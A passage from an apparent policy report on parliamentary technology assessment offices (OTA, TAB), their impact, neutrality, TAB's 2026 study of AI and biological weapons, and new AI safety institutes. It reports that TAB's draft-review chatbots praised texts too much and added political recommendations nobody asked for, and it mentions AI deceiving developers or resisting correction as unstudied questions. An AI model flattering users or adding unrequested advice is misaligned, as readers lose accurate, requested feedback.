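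A more defensible claim is that an office advising on very large sums can pay for itself even if it rarely changes a decision. If OTA's report made Congress one percentage point more likely to reject a $5 billion programme, the expected saving was $50 million, or more than two years of OTA's budget. This estimate counts only money. OTA had found no proof that screening helped older people, but it may still have helped some of them. If so, the estimate should also include the health they lost.

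Supporters also credited a 1992 OTA report with saving an estimated $14 million by finding that state and federal authorities did not need to regulate technology in special care units for the elderly. That figure is the cost of rules that nobody introduced, so it depends on a guess about what the authorities would otherwise have done. The people who added up OTA's savings also chose which reports to count. A proper account would include reports that led Congress to spend more and those that had no effect.

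### What the offices count

Asking members is the obvious way to find out whether they use the advice. In TAMI's chapter on impact, *Towards a Framework for Assessing the Impact of Technology Assessment* (2004), Hennen, Bellucci and colleagues found "very little available information" on attempts to measure impact in Europe. Twenty-two years later, Grunwald's account of TAB's impact still consists of examples, with no survey of members and no count of how often they cite its reports. In the United States, an unnamed Senate aide critical of OTA guessed in 1995 that most members of Congress would "just stare blankly" if a pollster asked what OTA had accomplished.

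In the absence of surveys, the offices and their supporters rely on other signs of use.

| Sign of use | Example | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Praise from members | Members commend TAB in debates and in conversation | Praise costs nothing, and members who ignore TAB have no reason to mention it |
| Time on the agenda | More committees have discussed TAB's reports; plenary debates have drawn on them, for instance on food waste | A committee can discuss a report and change nothing |
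| Requests for studies | The Bundestag once proposed nearly 70 topics for 12 places | Proposing a topic is free, and a member may want the study mainly to show concern |
| Appearances before committees | At its busiest, OTA testified more than once a week on average | Testimony shows that a committee listened, not what it did next |
| Bills informed | One OTA study on climate change helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation, according to Houghton | The number depends on how many bills members introduced |
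| Sales and visits | The government's printing office sold 48,000 OTA reports in 1980; TAB reports more visits to its website | Students, companies and officials may account for most of them |

Time on a committee's agenda is probably the most informative of these signs, because committees have little time to spare. It is especially good evidence when the committee does not oversee the office, as when the Bundestag's economics committee takes up a TAB report.

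OTA reports in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* that most of its studies began with a joint request from a committee's chair and senior minority member. This suggests that leading members of both parties wanted the work, but it doesn't show whether the hundreds of members who held neither post did too.

An office may also judge its performance by what is easiest to measure. According to EPTA's entry on Austria, the country's ITA, which belongs to an academy, uses academic publications, conference talks and research grants, and finds political impact harder to measure. Its researchers therefore have a professional reason to write for other researchers, even when a two-page note would be more useful to a member of parliament.

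### Turnover, low visibility and scarce attention

Turnover on the research committee means that many members may not know about earlier reports. Grunwald estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of the committee is new after an election. If that happened twice in a row, only 4 to 16 per cent of the original members would remain. Some who leave the committee stay in parliament and may take what they learned to another one, but TAB still has to rebuild trust with its main client every few years.

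The early election of 2025 made this harder. TAB had presented its work to the old committee in a public session in March 2024, and in early June 2025 it had to introduce itself to a new one. TAB held all of its larger Bundestag events of those two years in 2024, according to its latest activity report.

New members are unlikely to have heard of TAB from the news. Grunwald describes its public visibility as rather low, with a few exceptions such as the blackout study. He suspects that journalists prefer polarising statements, which an office working for every party has to avoid. In an older account, EPTA describes TAB's work as "very well known" among many groups in society. Both may be right, because EPTA was referring to trade associations, research institutions and ministries, whose staff follow such reports as part of their jobs.

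Even members who know the office have little time for it. TAMI reported that about 10,000 people were lobbying in Brussels and that most European policymakers got their information mainly from interest groups. Those findings date from around the 1990s, but a small office is still at a disadvantage, because it may offer 200 pages on a whole subject when a lobbyist can hand a member one page on that afternoon's amendment vote.

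A study's content can also discourage members from using it. Members often hope a study will show them which option is right. From an honest study, they may instead learn that experts disagree and that a group they had not thought of will object. This makes the decision better informed but harder, and a busy member may reasonably put the report aside until someone forces a decision. Shorter reports take less time to read, but they do not remove the disagreement.

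### What a sound evaluation would need

An evaluation has to begin before the study does. TAB's current programme, for example, includes work on deep geothermal energy. An evaluator could ask members and their staff now what they know about the subject, which policies they favour and whose advice they trust, and ask again after publication. Without the first round, the evaluator would have to rely on members' memories of what they used to think, which are unreliable. TAB should also record in advance who should use the study and for which decision, so that nobody can pick a flattering result afterwards.

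The evaluator would then follow the report through committee papers, drafts of bills and ministry documents. General ideas can't show the report's influence, because they could have come from anywhere. An unusual figure or a newly identified gap in the law is better evidence if it first appears in TAB's report and later in a draft. The evaluator should interview the officials who wrote the draft, as well as people who ignored or disliked the report. Guston's interviews after the Boston citizens' panel came close to this method.

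Estimating what would have happened without the study is harder. An evaluator could compare how parliament handled the chosen topics with how it handled similar ones that the Bundestag turned down. The comparison would be imperfect, because the consensus rule probably favours topics on which the parties can already cooperate. For short briefs, TAB could run a fairer test by sending each one to a randomly chosen half of the interested members a few weeks before the rest. Some members would pass the brief on to colleagues, which would make any effect harder to detect, but the delay would do little harm.

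The result of an evaluation also depends on when it is done. An evaluation one year after the clock-change vote would have recorded a major success, and even a ten-year wait would have missed the reissue of OTA's 1975 report on tanker safety in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Checking after one, five and ten years would catch more cases of both kinds and show whether a report's influence survived an election.

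A report can have a large impact and still do harm, for example by leading parliament to ban a safe technology. Independent specialists should therefore check later whether the report's main judgements were right. Neither the office nor its operator should choose these specialists or the evaluator, and parliament should agree to publish the findings before it sees them. The Bundestag could try this before it next chooses TAB's operator.

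## Can advice to a parliament be neutral?

A parliamentary office can keep out of party politics, but giving useful advice requires value judgements. People who argue about whether such an office is neutral often mean different things by "neutral".

### What "neutral" can mean

There are at least four:

- An office is non-partisan if it takes no party's side.
- It is disinterested if nobody with a stake in the outcome, including its own operator, influences what it finds.
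- It is balanced if it reports every serious position on the subject.
- It is value-free if its reports contain no judgements about what is good, bad or important.

An office can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, one contractor wrote OTA's 1984 paper on missile defence without the usual advisory panel, so the paper could have been disinterested without being balanced.

Parliaments can limit the first three through how they set up the advisory body, but no arrangement of this kind can make an assessment value-free. An evenly split board or a consensus rule discourages partisanship, a contract can restrict the operator's influence, and a panel whose members disagree can point out a missing argument.

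OTA reviewed the evidence on lie detectors in 1983, and in 1988 Congress strictly limited their use by employers, partly because of OTA's findings, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* (2005). In a hypothetical firm with 1,000 employees, ten of whom steal, a test that is right nine times out of ten about thieves and honest people alike would catch nine of the thieves. It would also accuse 99 honest employees, so 11 of every 12 people it accused would be innocent.

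Both results are correct, but a report that studied only theft would help the employers' case, and one that studied only false accusations would help the unions'. An assessor who covers both must still decide whether to also study what happens to people who lose their jobs after a false result and whether the test itself harms employees who pass. Studying either question would take time and strengthen somebody's case.

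OTA found that in criminal investigations the polygraph did better than chance, "but with error rates that could be considered significant". Whether an error rate is significant depends on how bad one thinks it is to accuse an innocent person. The general question, as EPTA's project page *Technology Assessment and Normativity* puts it, is what counts as a positive or negative consequence, "and for whom". Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019) add in *Making the invisible visible* that the values behind such judgements often stay hidden.

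This does not turn the findings into opinions. Given the assumptions, the test accuses 99 honest people whatever anyone thinks of employers.

### Neutrality as a way to survive

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, Bimber links experts' behavior to the structure of the institution they serve. OTA depended on many committees and both parties, so it could not take sides without risking their support. If this is right, its staff could act impartially without being unusually fair-minded.

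The experience of Russell Peterson, who ran OTA after its founding director and before John Gibbons, fits this account. According to The New Atlantis, Peterson made the office more independent by stopping board members from placing their own aides there. He then consulted more than 5,000 outsiders and drew up a list of subjects for OTA to study, one of which was population growth, including contraception. As Peterson remembered it, the proposal infuriated Senator Orrin Hatch, a board member, even though OTA had not published any conclusion about contraception. Peterson resigned in early 1979, after less than a year and a half.

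Gibbons kept OTA out of such fights. In 1991, a joint project of two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, reported that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, largely because it avoided firm stands. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) quotes this finding but argues that the strategy left OTA with few enemies and no constituency. The essay suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with one party's support.

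Taking sides seems unlikely to have saved OTA, because the Democrats were its more likely patrons and they lost both chambers in 1994. *The Death of an Agency* (Bimber 1998) lists the lack of a constituency among the reasons Congress chose to close OTA. But that constituency could have been a large number of members from both parties who used the office, and serving them would not have required OTA to take sides.

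### The honest broker and the pragmatist model

Bimber explains why an office might choose to be neutral. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke contrasts the issue advocate, who uses evidence to argue for one course of action, with the honest broker, who uses it to widen or clarify the choices. If asked how to reduce emissions from heating, an advocate of heat pumps would supply evidence for heat pumps, while an honest broker would also cover insulation, district heating and a higher carbon price. Pielke accepts open advocacy as a normal part of democracy and objects mainly to advocates who present their case as pure science.

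An honest broker aims for balance and does not have to be value-free. But no report can list every option, and leaving one out can matter more than anything the report says about the others.

Grunwald uses Pielke's term for TAB's role and bases it on an older theory of democracy. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the American philosopher John Dewey observed that people's actions affect others who had no part in them. A factory and its customers may gain from a sale while people downstream get the polluted water. Dewey thought that the main task of politics was to regulate such indirect consequences, and that everyone should be able to take part in deciding how. In his view, experts are needed to trace the consequences, but their expertise gives them no special right to decide how to respond.

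The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed this into a "pragmatist" model of advice, which he contrasted with two others. In the technocratic model, experts work out the best solution and politicians carry it out. In the decisionist model, politicians choose the goals and experts merely find the means. In the pragmatist model, each side questions the other, so learning what is possible may change what politicians want. Ideally, their exchange prepares a debate among citizens.

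In Grunwald's version, researchers present options with their costs, risks and likely conflicts, and politicians choose among them. He borrows a comparison in which researchers draw the maps and politicians navigate. The comparison is good partly because maps, like advice, are selective, and a map made for drivers leaves out most of what a hiker needs.

Grunwald separates the roles of TAB and parliament so sharply that his account sometimes sounds closer to the decisionist model. Parliament sets the question, TAB answers it, and parliament decides. The pragmatist element is TAB's contact with parliament between these steps, for instance when a preliminary study leads members to change their question. Because TAB deals mostly with members of parliament, it does less for the wider public debate that Dewey and Habermas wanted.

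Grunwald treats the model as an ideal for identifying shortcomings. He acknowledges that assessment gets drawn into power struggles and that no one can strictly separate facts from values. He proposes that assessors disclose their assumptions and value judgements and make each step of the argument traceable. This helps with the judgements they know they have made, but they need a reviewer who disagrees with them to find the others.

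### Should assessors take a side?

Delvenne and Parotte (2018) argue in *Breaking the myth of neutrality* that disclosure doesn't go far enough. They say technology assessment has always been political, usually in favour of wider participation, and that its choice of topics shows this. Choosing to study "sustainable consumption" or "mass surveillance and citizens' rights" already implies a view of what matters. One European project on ageing went further and urged policymakers to "ensure basic care for everyone".

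They also argue that claiming to be neutral has not protected the offices, because a neutral office has no allies who will take a political risk to save it. Congress closed OTA even though its board was split evenly between the two parties, and every Flemish party except the Greens approved closing the Flemish institute.

Delvenne and Parotte base their alternative on the Belgian philosopher Chantal Mouffe, who thinks that rational debate cannot remove political conflict and that democracy needs such conflict. In her view, opponents should treat each other as legitimate adversaries rather than enemies to destroy. Delvenne and Parotte want each office to state its values and the future it hopes for, work out which politicians share them, and strengthen its allies while weakening its adversaries. An office could refuse projects that conflict with its values. If an adversary requested a study,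 the staff should rework the question to reflect those values.

In a 2019 debate with Delvenne, moderated by Nierling and Torgersen, Grunwald agreed that assessment cannot be neutral about democracy and must defend it when it is under pressure. But he thought this commitment required assessors to be unbiased about particular technologies, because a democratic process has to include everyone's perspective. In his view, assessors may reach a clear position, for example on an energy technology, if a fair and inclusive assessment leads to one, but they may not start with one as a lobbyist would.

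Delvenne rejected the distinction between the two levels. He argued that technologies themselves favour some ways of living over others, and that an assessor who works towards a zero-carbon society has already taken a position. He also said that assessors were neither ready, able nor willing to serve populist politicians as they had served others.

Delvenne is right that no assessment is value-free, but that doesn't mean an office should pick allies. Judges have political opinions and must use judgement to apply the law, yet we can still tell whether a judge has listened to both parties. If the office's staff rewrote a member's request to suit their own values, the member would be right to complain. In the Bundestag, the member's party could also block the office's next programme in response.

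The evidence from closed offices is also weak for both sides, because there have been so few offices. Delvenne and Parotte concede in a footnote that one could ask whether neutrality helped the surviving offices, but they doubt that anyone could establish the cause. Grunwald credits the consensus rule with sparing TAB the partisan trouble that OTA had.

Delvenne and Parotte also acknowledge that right-wing parties may sometimes be correct that these offices lean left, and they know of no complaints that an office leaned right. OTA's record is a little more mixed, since according to The New Atlantis its reports on industrial policy annoyed Republicans and its reports on deregulation annoyed Democrats. Even so, if an office suspected of leaning left published a list of its adversaries, it would confirm the suspicion.

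Their argument is strongest when a government attacks the conditions honest advice depends on, such as the freedom to publish an unwelcome finding. An office should openly resist such attacks. But parties often accuse each other of endangering democracy, and unelected staff are poorly suited to judge those accusations. It would be safer for the office to write down in advance what it will refuse to do for anyone, such as suppressing or altering a result.

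### Options or recommendations

Honest brokers usually offer policy options without recommending one, which protects legislators' right to make the value judgement. To recommend a ban on lie detector tests, for example, an assessor would have to decide how many false accusations are acceptable for each thief caught, and voters did not elect the assessor to decide that. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes OTA's role as showing where experts agreed and where questions remained open, so that legislators could make the value choices.

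Offering options instead of recommendations also protects the office. According to The New Atlantis, it was the only way for OTA to stay on good terms with its bipartisan overseers. A recommendation gives the losing side a reason to attack whoever made it and lets busy members accept or reject the report without looking at the analysis.

Recommendations can also hide disagreement. Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, who later worked at the National Academies, said that organisers of the Academies' study panels sometimes avoided conflicting views so that members could agree. A unanimous recommendation from such a panel is weaker evidence of expert agreement than legislators might assume.

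Still, options can frustrate legislators. A leading congressman once complained to the *New York Times*, "We need clear strategic advice." *Policy analysis at OTA* (1993), a staff review of 18 OTA reports, listed the analysis of options among the reports' weaknesses. In some reports, readers could hardly locate the findings and options. Current and former congressional staff thought OTA generally did well on objectivity, with some lapses.

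A list of options can also steer the reader. A moderate restriction looks more reasonable when it is listed between a total ban and no rules at all. If one option costs more and achieves less by every standard members care about, presenting it as an equal alternative misleads them.

Some technical questions have a clear answer. OTA found no scientific validity in using the polygraph to screen personnel for security purposes, and offering Congress the opposite finding as an option would have been absurd. In 1994 it judged that a plan to spend more than $1 billion on new social security computers was sound, but that too little thought had gone into how staff would use them. OTA gave firm judgements in both cases and still left Congress to decide what to do.

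When the answer depends on values, an assessor can give conditional advice. Suppose legislators want at least half of those accused in the imaginary firm to be guilty. If the test still catches nine thieves, it can accuse at most nine of the 990 honest employees, so it must clear more than 99 per cent of them. A test that clears only 90 per cent fails this standard, and the assessor can say so without choosing the standard. Conditional advice takes more work than a list of options because someone has to find out which standards members hold, but it gives them something to vote on.

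### When parties dispute the evidence

This division of labour is harder to maintain when a party rejects the findings themselves. In Germany, the AfD is the only larger party that flatly rejects the science of human-caused climate change, according to the news service Clean Energy Wire. The AfD parliamentary group's 2026 motion, *Beendigung der Mitwirkung der Bundesrepublik Deutschland am Zwischenstaatlichen Ausschuss für Klimaänderungen*, called for Germany to leave the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and reorient its national scientific advice on climate and the environment. On 5 March the Bundestag sent the motion to several committees, including the one that commissions TAB, according to the committee report by Aeikens, Hahn and colleagues.

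An office that took a position halfway between the AfD and climate scientists would misreport the evidence. A position is serious if specialists can check the evidence for it, regardless of how many seats its supporters hold. The office should report that the dispute exists, test the claims and state the result, even though this will favour one party on that question. It remains non-partisan if it tests every party's claims equally strictly, including popular claims about the dangers of genetically modified food.

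Some challenges to evidence are reasonable. One parliamentary question in the Bundestag was about how the government checks which decisions relied on a study that a journal has since retracted. An advisory office should be able to explain how it checks its own reports for reliance on retracted studies, whoever asks and for whatever reason.

An office cannot expect to end such disputes. Bimber told The Washington Spectator that closing OTA helped clear the way for an "anti-science mood" among Republicans. His claim is hard to test, and even while OTA was open, its reports on missile defence did not settle the debate on that subject.

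The AfD attacks other scientific advisers but has so far worked with TAB. It had been in the Bundestag since 2017, so it presumably supported the unanimous renewal of TAB's contract in 2023. Grunwald contrasts that renewal with the harm that populist parties have done to similar bodies in some other European countries. Three months after the Bundestag referred the AfD's climate motion, the committee approved TAB's new programme under the consensus rule. The AfD may work with TAB because, as an opposition party, it values studies that it could not get from a ministry.

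TAB has faced only a mild test of this cooperation. Its recent report on climate-friendly shipping went through the rapporteurs' group with an AfD member present, but the report did not address whether the climate is changing. The group would find it harder to reach consensus on a study that directly contradicted the party's view of the evidence. Grunwald calls parliamentary technology assessment "fragile and vulnerable".

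## How have these bodies dealt with AI so far?

Parliamentary offices have studied AI mostly through its uses, such as fake videos, staff management and health care. They have written much less about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and about whether anyone can control it. TAB's report on AI and biological weapons, which the Bundestag's research committee accepted in July 2026, does address a question about frontier AI, but it also shows how hard it is for an office that relies on published knowledge to keep up.

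### What they have studied

TAB's 2023 overview of ChatGPT, produced in two months, explained large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and discussed their built-in limits and possible uses in education and research. *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) counts TAB among the first parliamentary offices to be asked for such an overview. The table shows selected work from several bodies.

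| Body | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| STOA | 2021 | Deepfakes, in a study by researchers from the Rathenau Institute, ITAS and other institutes |
| TAB | 2023 | ChatGPT and other language models |
| POST | January 2024 | Policy implications of AI |
| EPTA | 2024 | AI and democracy, a joint report by its members |
| GAO | October 2024 | How companies train, test and release generative AI |
| OPECST | November 2024 | Generative AI after ChatGPT |
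| GAO | April 2025 | Environmental and human effects of generative AI |
| TAB | March 2026 | Deepfakes |
| TAB | August 2026 | AI and biological weapons |

The offices' work on AI reflects their broader differences. Members of parliament wrote OPECST's report, which made 18 recommendations, including one that the United Nations should lead global AI governance. POST described the policy debate and made no recommendations. GAO's 2024 assessment dealt more directly than most with the development of frontier models, because it looked at what companies do before they release one.

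In 2026, TAB also covered the analysis of employee data in public administration, and a set of topic briefs in November included AI-assisted interpreting and data centres in space, according to TAB's *News* (2026). The programme the committee approved in June adds AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own. The Bundestag has also held hearings on AI, which take less time to prepare than a study. The Bundestag's *Fachgespräch* (2026) notices of 9 October and 6 November concern expert sessions on AI safety in the age of agents and on AI's effects on the labour market.

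The Austrian parliament's monitoring report, by Fischer and colleagues, has a similar mix. Four of its 18 topics are about AI: its effects on skills and first jobs, chatbots for lonely people, autonomous laboratories, and generative AI in democracy.

None of the titles on either list is mainly about whether an AI model might deceive its developers or resist correction, what happens when AI systems do AI research, or who decides that a new model is safe enough to release. The Bundestag's session on agents probably came closest. Members tend to ask about things their voters have already encountered, and AI companies hold much of the evidence on the other questions. But by Collingridge's reasoning, an office should take up these questions early.

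### How the biological weapons report came about

The Bundestag's defence committee asked for the study, and the research committee commissioned it from TAB, probably in the topic round that ended in July 2024. TAB ordered two expert papers. For one, a Fraunhofer institute reviewed the existing rules on biological weapons and sensitive research. For the other, a centre for science and peace research at the University of Hamburg (ZNF) worked with a Vienna institute to examine what knowledge and equipment such weapons require. The Hamburg team presented its results in March 2025 after five months' research, according to ZNF's *Biotechnology And Artificial Intelligence*. Harald König of TAB then wrote the report with help from his colleague Arnold Sauter.

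The published dates seem to conflict. The Bundestag's printed report, *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), is dated 10 June, four weeks before the committee accepted it. But König's bibliography lists web pages he consulted on 30 June, and the committee's chair and the rapporteurs of all five parliamentary groups signed the foreword on 8 July. TAB's English summary, *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, also gives 8 July as the date of approval.

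The committee therefore accepted the report before the Bundestag issued the final text under an earlier date, 10 June, which may be when the Bundestag registered the paper. TAB had delivered a version before the approval, because its hearing programme of 22 June, *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), describes the report as already submitted.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Probably July 2024 | The research committee commissions the study |
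| About October 2024 | The Hamburg team starts work |
| March 2025 | The Hamburg team presents its results |
| 10 June 2026 | Date on the printed report |
| 30 June 2026 | König is still consulting sources |
| 8 July 2026 | The committee accepts the report, and experts discuss it in public |
| 13 August 2026 | TAB announces the report and its English summary |

König had ten minutes of the 90-minute hearing to present the results, and five outside experts followed, according to TAB's *Biotechnology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts came from the German army's microbiology institute, a protein design laboratory, a peace research institute and two American biosecurity organisations, SecureBio and Sentinel Bio. No AI company was on the programme. The committee had already accepted the report, so the experts could inform members but not change the text.

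The study took about two years, which is normal for a full TAB project. The result is thorough, with more than 100 pages of analysis, but two years is a long time in a field where companies release new models every few weeks.

### What TAB concluded from the evidence

TAB looked at chatbots that pass on specialist knowledge, AI models that design biological molecules, and robotic laboratories that an AI system can help run. Most of the tests it reviewed concern chatbots.

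Models do very well on written tests. On a SecureBio test, experienced virologists with internet access answered 22 per cent of the questions in their own fields correctly, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent. But a person can know the right answer and still fail in the laboratory, where much depends on manual skill and on noticing that something has gone wrong.

Other researchers have compared people using chatbots with people using only ordinary internet tools. Their results differ:

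- Two larger studies from 2024 found no statistically significant benefit for planning or research tasks.
- The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that novices with AI were 4.7 times as likely to write workable laboratory instructions.
- Students in a 2026 study did much better with several chatbots on seven of eight sets of test questions, but AI did not help with the one task meant to imitate a complex project from start to finish.

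The result that mattered most to TAB came from an eight-week laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted basic tasks of the kind needed to produce a virus. The virus they used was easy to make and causes little or no illness. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with or without chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups could use the internet.

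Of the participants with AI, 5.2 per cent completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. The difference was not statistically significant. König says many experts had expected AI to help more.

TAB found the evidence inconclusive on whether AI could substantially lower the barriers to making biological weapons. It considered this unlikely at present for people with little or no specialist knowledge, but left the question open for trained biologists, whom the trial did not test. It also warned that design models might help dangerous genetic sequences get past screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA, although the redesigned proteins may not work. In TAB's view, AI cannot yet design an entirely new pathogen, and the most elaborate weapons will remain confined mainly to states.

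These are careful conclusions, but TAB reads too much into the trial when it writes in its summary that the result suggests chatbots are "no more effective than traditional internet tools" for such novices. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect on novices, but not against a moderate one. The 153 participants were split almost evenly, and about four people succeeded with AI and five without. If AI had really doubled the success rate, from about 7 to 13 per cent, a trial of this size would probably still have missed it. König also mentions in a footnote that participants with AI may have needed fewer attempts at some steps.

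### How old was the evidence?

The chatbots in the trial dated from the middle of 2025. They were about twelve months old when the committee accepted the report and more than thirteen months old when TAB announced it. The trial's results did not appear until February 2026, when the chatbots were already seven or eight months old, so a faster procedure at TAB and the Bundestag could have saved at most about five months.

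During those twelve months, the same three companies released at least seven newer models that König cites: five from Anthropic, one from Google and one from OpenAI. That is roughly one every seven weeks, not counting any he doesn't mention.

König also used newer evidence from the test results that companies published with their new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. These results were about three months old at acceptance. Some were more worrying than those of the trial. For the first time, a Claude model from early 2026 passed a threshold above which Anthropic could no longer rule out dangerous abilities in one area of biology.

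TAB therefore had to choose between an older laboratory experiment with human participants and newer results that it could hardly check, because the companies mostly kept the questions, the raw data and the graders' expertise secret, usually for security reasons. TAB had good grounds for trusting the experiment more, but its conclusion about novices therefore rested mainly on models that their makers had already replaced.

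Readers could easily miss this. The English summary gives the models' age in brackets, but the summary in the German report says what chatbots can "currently" do. The August announcement, TAB's *AI and biotechnology* (2026), refers to "current knowledge" without giving a date. A member who reads only one paragraph might think somebody had tested the newest models in a laboratory. TAB could prevent this by putting the date of the models next to every finding.

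Newer models may not have changed the result, since improved written answers do not necessarily improve a novice's laboratory skills, but nobody can tell without repeating the trial. TAB suggests that researchers may need to run such studies regularly, though it is expensive to repeat a trial for every new model when it takes months and needs a laboratory for more than a hundred people.

### What TAB proposed

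The report sets out options in four areas.

The first is the step from a digital design to real biological material. Germany could support an EU law requiring companies to check orders of synthetic DNA and the customers who place them. Public research funders could also require grant holders to buy only from companies that do so. This may be the most practical option, because it works whichever AI model a customer has used. But companies outside Europe may not have to follow the same rules, and TAB doubts that governments could agree on a worldwide requirement.

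Another option is to control access to the most powerful biological design models and to the data needed to build them. Users would have to prove more about themselves as the risk increased. TAB warns that such controls could slow medical research and put smaller institutes at a disadvantage, while doing little to stop a state.

TAB also suggests strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons but has no binding system for checking compliance. Full inspections have little chance of being adopted at present, so it proposes starting with detailed self-reporting and voluntary visits by experts from other countries. Germany could also invest in detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines quickly, and work with AI companies to identify users who intend harm.

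Some of this requires information that TAB does not have, because its studies rely on public knowledge and the expert papers it commissions. König therefore refers the details of the last set of options to ministries and parliamentary bodies with access to confidential information. This limit mattered less when TAB studied shipping or plastic waste, because much of the relevant science was public. With frontier AI, the companies hold many of the most important results, so members may have to ask someone other than TAB what a new model can do.

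TAB proposes a standing panel of experts to keep the assessment up to date. Its members could come from biology, biosecurity, AI development, industry, federal research institutes and the armed forces, among others. They would weigh the benefits of access controls against the harm to research and could advise on Germany's position in international talks.

The panel could be part of an "if-then" strategy, an idea TAB takes from the US National Academies. The experts would watch for early signs that AI can do something new or that attackers can obtain better resources. If a sign passed an agreed threshold, they would reassess the risk, and the authorities would tighten or relax their measures. For example, they could agree in advance to review access rules if a repeat of the laboratory trial showed that newer models doubled the novices' success rate.

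Agreeing on the response beforehand makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result. It would also suit a parliament that cannot order a new two-year study every time a company releases a model. But TAB does not propose specific thresholds or say who would appoint the panel and whether companies would have to share their test results with it. Without those results, the panel would meet more often than TAB publishes but would face the same gaps in the evidence. The AI developers on the panel would know the most about the models, but would also have an interest in where the thresholds were set.

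TAB went beyond listing options in one case, recommending continuous monitoring in its announcement. That recommendation is easy to defend because it follows from TAB's uncertainty. The report got some press coverage, which did not always focus on its caution. One headline listed on TAB's website described the risk of secret weapons production as constantly rising.

### Using AI to write about technology

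The offices also have to decide whether to use AI themselves. *Addressing Generative AI in Technology Assessment and Scientific Policy Advice* (2025), a poster by researchers from KIT and TAB, presents the views of GAO, POST, Finland's Committee for the Future and the Norwegian Board of Technology, among others. *Generative AI in Policy-Oriented Technology Assessment* (2025), by Jahnel, Nentwich and colleagues from ITAS, Austria's ITA and TAB, discusses possible uses, quality criteria and guidelines.

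TAB set up a working group in spring 2024 to test AI tools. In one pilot, it used software to sort more than 1.2 million social media posts and newspaper items into topics for its Foresight Reports. Generative AI then summarised the topics. *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (Mehler, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that this helped the team find gaps in its manual search, but also produced false results and distortions from unbalanced data, which took time to check.

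In another pilot, TAB built three chatbots to review draft reports, one as a scientific advisory board, one as a policy adviser and one as a panel of people from across society. Staff from several EPTA offices tried them on an EPTA report in Bern in October 2025. The chatbots were good at spotting repetition, hype and unclear language. But they missed things, praised the text too much and sometimes added political recommendations that nobody had asked for. An office that avoids taking sides would have to catch every such recommendation. Some staff thought using the chatbots took more time than it saved.

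TAB has found that AI saves time on small, repetitive jobs such as translations and image descriptions, but has not yet saved significant time overall in more complex work. Mehler and colleagues reported this in March 2026, partly about tests from the previous year, so newer tools may do better. ITAS staff also interviewed four TAB employees, who felt that their work had become somewhat faster, but that AI also leads people to produce more text, which others then need AI to get through.

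TAB adopted written rules in November 2025. TAB (2025) applies them to its own staff and to the outside experts and translators it pays. The main ones are:

- Only people can be authors, and they are responsible for everything they take from an AI tool.
- AI must never be the only source for something TAB intends to publish. Staff have to check its output against other sources.
- Authors must disclose their use of AI, except for checking spelling and grammar.
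- Staff may put confidential drafts only into tools that comply with EU data protection law, do not keep the data for long and do not train on it.
- AI may not decide on the quality of an expert paper, a proposal or a report.

The rules protect confidential documents better than confidential questions. Staff may use AI search tools regardless of where the provider stores data, on the grounds that they submit only individual questions. But a series of questions can reveal a committee's concerns before it makes them public, which could be awkward in a study for the defence committee.

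They also do little to reduce TAB's dependence on the companies it has to assess. Riousset and colleagues recognise this danger, since commercial providers may not share the values of independent researchers. TAB can reduce this dependence by running some models locally, as it did in one of its pilots, but this does not remove the models' faults. Eppler and Heil (2025) argue in *Generative KI für TA* that the structural risks of generative AI remain even as developers keep improving it.

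For now, TAB, which studies AI agents for the Bundestag, bans its own researchers from using AI tools that access personal, password-protected services, such as email, and act on a user's behalf. It will reconsider once the EU has further developed its rules on human oversight of such systems.

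## What do the new bodies built for AI do, and whom do they advise?

TAB had to leave some questions about AI and biological weapons to people with confidential information. Since 2023, governments have set up bodies that can get some of that information. The best equipped of these bodies test new models before their public release, which no parliamentary office does. But most of them serve governments, so members of parliament usually learn of their findings from published reports or from a minister who chooses what to pass on.

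| Body | Legal basis | Whom it serves | Size | Access to models | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No law of its own; part of a ministry | The British government | Over 100 technical specialists; roughly $80 million a year | Before release, if the company agrees | The government |
| US centre, now called CAISSI | No law of its own; part of the Commerce Department | The administration | $10 million a year | Before release, if the company agrees | The administration |
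| EU AI Office | A Commission decision, with powers from the EU's AI Act | The European Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand it | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |
| EU scientific panel | The AI Act | The AI Office and national authorities | Up to 60 experts | Through the AI Office | Confidentiality rules apply |
| UN scientific panel | A General Assembly resolution | UN member states | 40 experts | None of its own | The panel |
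| International AI Safety Report | An agreement at a 2023 summit | Governments and the public | About 100 experts | None of its own | The chair and the writers |

### A British institute that a minister can redirect

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its directors address their advice to the top of government, as in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

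No British law obliges a company to hand over an unreleased model. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, the minister for AI described weeks of talks with the companies and the US government to "retain access" for the institute (Narayan, 2026). The talks worked, and the institute's scientists were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But a government that has to negotiate for access could lose it, perhaps just when a company has a result it would rather not share.

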